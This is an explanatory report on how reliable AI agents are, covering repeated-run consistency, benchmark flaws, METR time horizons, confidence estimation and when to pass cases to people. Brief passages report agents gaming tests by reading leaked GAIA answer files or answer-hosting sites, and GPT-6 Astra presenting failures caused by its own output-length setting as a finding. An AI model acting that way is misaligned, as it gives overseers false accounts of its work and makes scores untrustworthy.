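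The error rate fell by 48%, and the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score fell by about 40%, so there is little sign that reliability lagged behind accuracy. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the airline error rate fell by 37% and the reliability gap by about a quarter. On GAIA, the error rate halved between the same two models, but the reliability gap shrank by only about a fifth. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The lag is clear on open-ended questions and much weaker in structured customer service.

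Consistency is the main exception to GPT-5.5's progress on the airline tasks. An agent with accuracy a has a total pass/fail variance of a(1 − a). The part that comes from differences between runs of the same task is (1 − C)/4, where C is outcome consistency. This part is 0.051 out of 0.239, or 21%, for GPT-5.2 and 0.043 out of 0.163, or 26%, for GPT-5.5. Differences between runs account for at least as large a share of the variance for GPT-5.5, so its higher accuracy is enough to explain the small rise in its consistency score. With only 26 tasks, the difference between 21% and 26% could easily be noise.

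### Flawed tasks and leaked answers

Some apparent unreliability comes from errors in the benchmark. The 24 airline tasks left out of the corrected set had errors such as wrong passenger details, travel dates in the past, and answer keys that required cancellations the policy forbids, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for that set.

The Princeton team ran GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting on both versions. Accuracy was 51.6% in Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7% in Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and discrimination from 0.62 to 0.75. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident in its correct answer looks overconfident. Robustness hardly changed. Across all the agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the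 flawed tasks almost always improved predictability and safety, but not consistency or robustness. A wrong key doesn't necessarily make results vary, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is marked wrong each time.

Those two pages use the old consistency formula, which scored a task as 0 if its runs had mixed results, so the overall score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The "xhigh" agent's score of 0.54 on the corrected set means that all five runs agreed on 14 of the 26 tasks. The range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency in Rabanser and colleagues' essay on the preprint comes from this stricter formula, so it isn't comparable with the tracker's current range of 0.55 to 0.87.

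GAIA had different problems. In the preprint's experiments, agents could open a folder containing a file with the correct answer, and file paths revealed the benchmark's name. Some agents also went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team fixed all three problems for the final version, and added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. A bug like that can make an agent look more consistent, because the agent fails those tasks every time.

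Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of agents' work, and the Princeton team used only one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce published research results, found that errors depend on the scaffold. Agents using one scaffold failed mostly by reporting the wrong quantity, while those using another failed mostly by running out of time or being unable to install required software. The Princeton team plans to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

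### Newer tests of repeated success

The original *τ-bench* from Yao and colleagues had 115 retail tasks as well as the 50 airline ones. In 2024, leading agents such as GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of all tasks, and the chance of eight successes in a row on a retail task was below 25%.

Average scores on its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, are now much higher. Claude Fable 5 led the airline tasks with 80.2% on October 22, 2026, according to *τ²-Bench Airline*, which the model-access company OpenRouter updates continuously. In another snapshot, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Sonnet 5.5 all scored between 78.7% and 79.9%. These averages don't measure how often an agent succeeds on every run. They may also overstate the models' ability, since *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) found that models with nearly perfect τ²-bench scores did worse on harder, automatically generated tasks of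 the same kind.

The largest recent test of repeated success is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3% of runs, and its estimated pass^20, the chance that all 20 runs of a task succeed, was 11.8%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of runs and had an estimated pass^20 of 46.9%. Between these two OpenAI models, average success rose by 12 points and pass^20 by 35, the reverse of the Princeton pattern.

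Other recent models have not made the same progress. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-5.6-sol solved 86.8% at least once and had a pass^20 of 22.0%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%, so even the most dependable model had less than a 50% chance of completing a randomly chosen task 20 times in a row.

The pass^20 figures are slightly too high because the study raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 runs for 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The difference between 47.5% and 46.9% is too small to establish a leader, because GPT-5.2's average success rate across 507 tasks has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that uncertainty in this benchmark makes it hard to name a clear winner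 even within one type of task. If results varied as much across the 26 airline tasks, the margin for those tasks would be about 14 points.

Coding tests show a similar split between models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave each agent five runs per task in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 on every run, while Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 on every run. A programmer who can test several attempts would do better with Opus 5.5, but one who has to accept the first attempt would prefer Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's results varied most between runs of the same task, yet its total score was the most stable because the good and bad runs cancelled out.

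Two other studies from October 2026 also found large differences between models. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied between runs on 18% of the 50 repeated tasks for a model listed as GPT-Sol and on 46% for one listed as Sonnet. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks in which they had to decide whether to proceed, change course or stop. When the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra passed as many tasks on all three attempts as on at least one. When the right decision was to change course, 11 of 13 agents passed no task on all three attempts. The failures on those tasks recurred, so running them again would not have helped much.

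Together, the newer tests weaken the claim that reliability always improves more slowly than accuracy. GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent than GPT-5.2 on business tasks, while several equally recent models are not. None of these studies repeats the Princeton tests of rephrasing or safety, so they don't change those findings.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement unless agents are almost perfectly accurate. They expect agents to stay below that level because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Near perfect accuracy, they accept the argument that developers should simply make models more capable, since a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent and could safely state 100% confidence every time.

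*Life After Benchmark Saturation* offers a partial test of the objection, because its agents scored close to the top of the scale. The study ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five times each in Codex. As the objection would predict, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, both in its results and in the number of tokens it used. But the agents' confidence was not a useful warning of failure. They passed 93% of runs on average but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, so a company that sent every low-confidence case to its staff would have had them checking mostly correct work.

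How reliable an agent must be depends on the stakes. For autonomous work where errors are costly, Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. At a thousand requests a day, that is between one failure a day and one every hundred days. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last. But they acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. GPT-6 Astra's jump in repeated success shows that progress can be fast, though its pass^20 of 47% is still far below the roughly 98% that an agent with 99.9% accuracy would score.

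## Why does a high average score say little about the next output?

An average success rate predicts a single run well only if that run resembles the runs that were averaged, and often it doesn't. An agent may always succeed at one task and always fail at another of the same length. Long tasks give errors more chances to occur, and the work people give an agent differs from test tasks.

### Uneven success

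METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

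Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of the mixed tasks. Its chance on a task picked at random is then also 50%. After one success on that task, the chance that the next run succeeds is 83%, and after one failure it is 17%. One trial of the actual task therefore predicts the next run better than the average does, but it doesn't help someone who needs a new task done only once.

GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it passed every time, because METR typically runs each task only six to eight times. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all eight runs 43% of the time.

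The pattern continued in later models. METR's tests included 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

Success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents inside OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). If half of all requests were of each kind, the average success rate would be 52%, which is 27 points away from the actual rate for either kind. METR found even larger differences between fields, with time horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

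### Errors over many steps

If a run succeeds only when all n of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability q, the run succeeds with probability q^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes a 100-step run only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 99% of such runs, it needs a per-step success rate of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
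|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose an agent misreads the request at the start of one run in ten and gets 10% of its steps in that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. It averages 99% per step and completes 90% of 100-step runs. An agent that makes exactly one fatal mistake in every 100-step run also averages 99% per step, but it never completes a run. Working out how often runs succeed therefore requires knowing how errors cluster, as well as the average per step.

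Recovering from errors matters just as much. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, its effective rate rises to 99.9%, and the share of 100-step runs that succeed rises from 37% to 90%. Voting among several attempts at each step can have a similar effect. Neither method helps with an error the agent can't undo, such as a refund already paid.

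*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested how well language models carry out long tasks. The models were given the plan and all the necessary facts, so they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing 693.

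But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size didn't remove this effect, but letting models reason before answering largely did. Assuming a constant error rate per step is therefore too optimistic for long runs by models that don't reason first.

### How METR fits a time horizon

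METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The task set it used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If it has no time from a professional, a researcher estimates how long the task would take. Agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

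For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 1/2. Solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). A time horizon measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

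The estimates are imprecise, especially for the best models. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

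It added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is now about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

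### A constant risk of failure

An airline or a hospital needs to know the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, which may be far below its 50% horizon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model relating the two in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). The model assumes that for every minute a task would take a person, the agent runs the same small risk λ of an error that makes it fail the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), the formula for radioactive decay.

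At the 50% horizon, T, this chance is 1/2, so λ = ln 2 / T. Setting e^(−λt) equal to p and solving gives:

t = T × ln(1/p) / ln 2

For p = 0.8 the result is about 0.32T, and for p = 0.99 it is about 0.0145T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. METR's figure for GPT-5, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, was 25 minutes, or 0.18 of the 50% horizon. Ord's model predicts 44 minutes. OpenAI's earlier o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, compared with the 30 minutes Ord's model predicts.

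Part of the difference comes from METR's methods. Until March 2026, a fitting mistake made all the curves too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. When METR reviewed its statistics, it also found that errors in the human completion times probably lower the 80% horizons further, perhaps by about 20%. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A ratio of 0.18 is therefore only weak evidence against a constant risk.

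Uneven success across tasks is another possible explanation. If some tasks carry a high risk of failure per minute and others a low one, the agent fails many of the risky tasks even when they are short, but completes much longer safe ones. The combined success curve then falls quickly at first and flattens later, even if the risk is constant within each task. A Weibull curve, which extends Ord's formula to e^(−(λt)^k), can describe this pattern. The risk per minute is constant when k = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. GPT-5's two horizons imply a k of about 0.67. In METR's review, Weibull curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as its standard curves did.

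Curves that match on the available data can still differ widely at 99%. Each row below uses GPT-5's measured 50% horizon, and the last two also use its measured 80% horizon.

| Curve for GPT-5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 14 seconds |

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR doesn't choose among such extrapolations because it can't tell from its tests which is right. Writing for METR, one of the original paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole set contained. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2% were impossible because of broken instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would estimate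 every model's 99% horizon as zero.

The 80% horizon has a milder version of the same problem. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. If an agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent is no worse at the easier tasks.

Short tasks can distort the 50% horizon too. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show the model passing every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell even though the record had only improved, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

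METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but their similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because both trends come from the same fitted curves. The 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do alone in work that needs a success rate of 98% or more because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot.

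### Passing the test and doing the job

Even a precise horizon would apply only to work that resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions and produce results that software can score. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations, knowledge of a particular codebase and standards that nobody has written down.

METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. In a comparison from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of the work METR's reviewers examined was ready to use as is. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules. Newer models may do much better, but an automatic test will still miss any requirement it doesn't check.

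More recent experiments found a smaller gap. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the best result will seem to make progress even if nothing has improved. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to speed up the training, but the gains vanished when METR reran their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR judged only about 70% of the best models' contributions good enough for the project's maintainer to accept.

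The November 2026 update included work that depends on judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

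Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested AI agents on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the tasks included designing graphics and planning research, and graders used the criteria that apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

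The 65% is an average over parts of an output, and one failed part can make the whole output unusable. For example, in a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone relying on the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the rest of it was.

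In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. The models would have done slightly better on a random sample of Epoch's work, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

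### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the largest body of evidence on real delegated work. It uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at its researchers' tasks and to group the tasks by how long a person would need. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

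The November figures count work that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks this way in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates are averages over the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed during the year. OpenAI acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement. The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If those were mostly open-ended tasks, the published rates would be too high for research as a whole.

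### How large is the gap?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's data contradict forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam estimates METR 80% horizons for current models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. These estimates are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's internal 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes.

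A rough check supports Naam's figure of 12 minutes. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October rates, each placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its time range, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, the gap at 50% is roughly 18-fold, which is still large but much smaller than 133-fold.

Critics have objected that the capabilities index may be a poor basis for the conversion, and that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. They also point out that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible and the agent faced a constant risk of failure on the rest, its 50% horizon would be 23% shorter than without the impossible tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 73% shorter. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an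 80% horizon. Some impossible tasks are likely, because researchers try ideas that don't work, but a 15% share would explain only about a fourfold gap.

Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate could make success rates understate or overstate agents' ability. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder and vaguer work, so success rates would rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. But researchers may also learn what agents do badly and keep that work for themselves, which would make the agents look better. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove either effect, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

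The two sets of hours may not be equivalent either. METR times professionals who are new to a task, while an OpenAI researcher who knows the codebase might finish the same work much faster. A two-hour task at OpenAI could therefore count as considerably longer in METR's tests, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

Naam is probably right that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do alone in everyday research, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the chosen success rate and on which tasks people delegate. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by asking researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. If the researchers also failed many of these tasks, impossible tasks would explain more of the gap.

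## Can a system tell which of its own outputs are wrong?

An average success rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. If a system could flag its own likely mistakes, staff would only have to check those. To do this, it needs a confidence score that tends to be lower when the output is wrong. Users can get such a score without access to the model's internal workings, from the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes, the confidence it states, or the agreement between several answers to the same question.

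Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Both measures depend on wording as well as content. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about France's capital, but the model divides its probability between them. The P(True) method avoids this by showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true, and measuring the probability that it replies "True".

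Stated confidence is easier to collect, since the software only has to ask the model for a number, but its meaning depends on when the software asks. According to *CALIBER* (2026), a number given before answering estimates whether the model can solve the problem, while a number given afterwards estimates whether that particular answer is right. The second number may also reflect how committed the model is to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in four models that reason before answering, stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would stick with its answer than whether the answer was correct.

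To measure agreement, the software submits the same question several times and calculates the share of runs that gave the most common answer. This works well for numerical and multiple-choice answers. Free text is harder because two sentences can differ in every word and still mean the same thing.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. Their method has four steps:

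1. The model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A language model compares the answers. If each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question, they go into the same cluster.
3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster. If it can't see the probabilities, it uses the share of answers in each cluster, which works about as well.
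4. It calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is a cluster's probability and the sum covers all clusters.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, it is about 0.80. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. A high value suggests that the answer depends on chance.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a discrimination of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies, which they split into 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, then measured how much new answers to those questions varied.

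The clustering can go wrong. When a model answered a question about a launch date with "1 October 1998" on some runs and "1998" on others, the method counted these as two different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

### Mistakes that repeat

A bigger weakness is that a model may give the same wrong answer every time. The entropy is then 0, as it is for a unanimous correct answer. Of the two airline agents described earlier, B makes random errors that would show up as disagreement, but A always fails on partly flown trips and would look certain on those. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and did not expect it to catch systematic ones. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

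*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that semantic entropy's discrimination was 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 on other errors.

Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by 13 percentage points. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but comparing its answers is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

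Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its sampled answers helps identify the wrong ones. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Their combined score is the simple average of the two signals. The table shows how well each method separates correct answers from wrong ones.

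| Method | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both signals, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Asking twice and using both signals worked better than asking eight times and using either one alone. But a discrimination of 0.75 means that the wrong answer scores higher than the right one in a quarter of pairs. The scores also seem better suited to choosing which answers to review than to choosing between answers. In Althoubi's experiments, weighting votes by confidence did not reliably beat a simple majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

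### Agents judging their own work

Agents have more trouble judging their own work than models have judging their answers to single questions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished piece of code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

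| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before any code was written tended to rank the tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution anchors the later judgement. Estimates made during the work helped little, because confidence fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

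Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and it did fail. The instruction raised Claude's discrimination, or how well its estimates separated good code from bad, from 0.55 to 0.64. It lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount, so it didn't improve discrimination.

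Later models may do better. GPT-5.5's discrimination on the airline tasks is 0.72, well above these figures, but customer service differs too much from coding for a direct comparison.

Even if an agent's confidence in each step of a long run is perfectly calibrated, the chance that the whole run succeeds also depends on how errors cluster. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore has agents estimate at every step whether the whole run will succeed.

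*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence in later steps. A more promising approach is to train a separate, simple model on features of the complete trajectory. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports that this improved both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. The method requires past runs with known outcomes, and it produces a score only after the run ends, too late to stop an action such as issuing a refund.

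### The trade between errors and coverage

A selective system answers only when its confidence exceeds a cutoff. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) ranks answers by confidence and counts the errors among the highest-ranked ones to calculate risk at each level of coverage. Raising the cutoff reduces coverage, but it reduces risk only if the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

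*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, shows on 4,326 factual questions that models can avoid errors by declining to answer, but lose some correct answers too. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they were inconsistent. With this check, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, and its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Both models lost fewer correct answers than wrong ones, but about 13% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro still gave were wrong, as were 25% of GPT-5's.

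### When to pass a case to a person

The right cutoff depends on what reviews and errors cost. Let c be the probability that an output is correct, r the cost of a review and e the cost of an error. Acting without a review costs (1 − c) × e on average. If the reviewer catches every error, a review costs r. Acting unattended is therefore cheaper when (1 − c) × e < r, which gives the deferral rule:

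c > 1 − r/e

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, the system should act without review only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. For a $50 error, the threshold is 90%. Reviewers miss some errors, which makes reviews less valuable. If they miss half, the threshold for a $500 error falls to 98%.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the general principle to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with points, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining scores 0. On average, answering then scores at least as well as declining when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). In the airline example, λ is 99, because acting correctly saves a $5 review, while acting wrongly costs $495 more than the review.

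The rule works only if c is accurate. Suppose the airline agent is 99.5% confident about 600 of its thousand daily requests and passes the other 400 to staff. If its confidence is accurate, it makes three errors, and errors and reviews together cost $3,500 a day, which is $1,500 less than reviewing everything. If it is right on only 95% of those 600 requests, it makes 30 errors, and the total rises to $17,000, which is $12,000 more than reviewing everything. Underconfidence is less dangerous, since each unnecessary review costs only $5.

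A company can correct overconfidence by comparing past estimates with results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex and reduced its average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But this correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so discrimination doesn't improve. With a discrimination of 0.58, most corrected estimates would be close to the 35% average, and the deferral rule would send nearly all the code to a person, which is safe but saves no work.

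Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decide when to decline. The models declined hardly any more often as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. Using software to apply the threshold to the models' stated confidence worked better. On a set of very hard academic questions with penalties of at least 10 points, this raised the average score of each of the ten models, but all ten scores stayed below zero, so the models would have done better to decline every question.

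### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining, even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365, as with a stranger's birthday. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess.

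*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the final version of the same work, illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, with 20.6% of the factual questions right compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined most questions.

The incentive explains why wrong answers persist, but some also come from the first stage of training. In that stage, models learn to imitate a large body of text, and some facts appear in it too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

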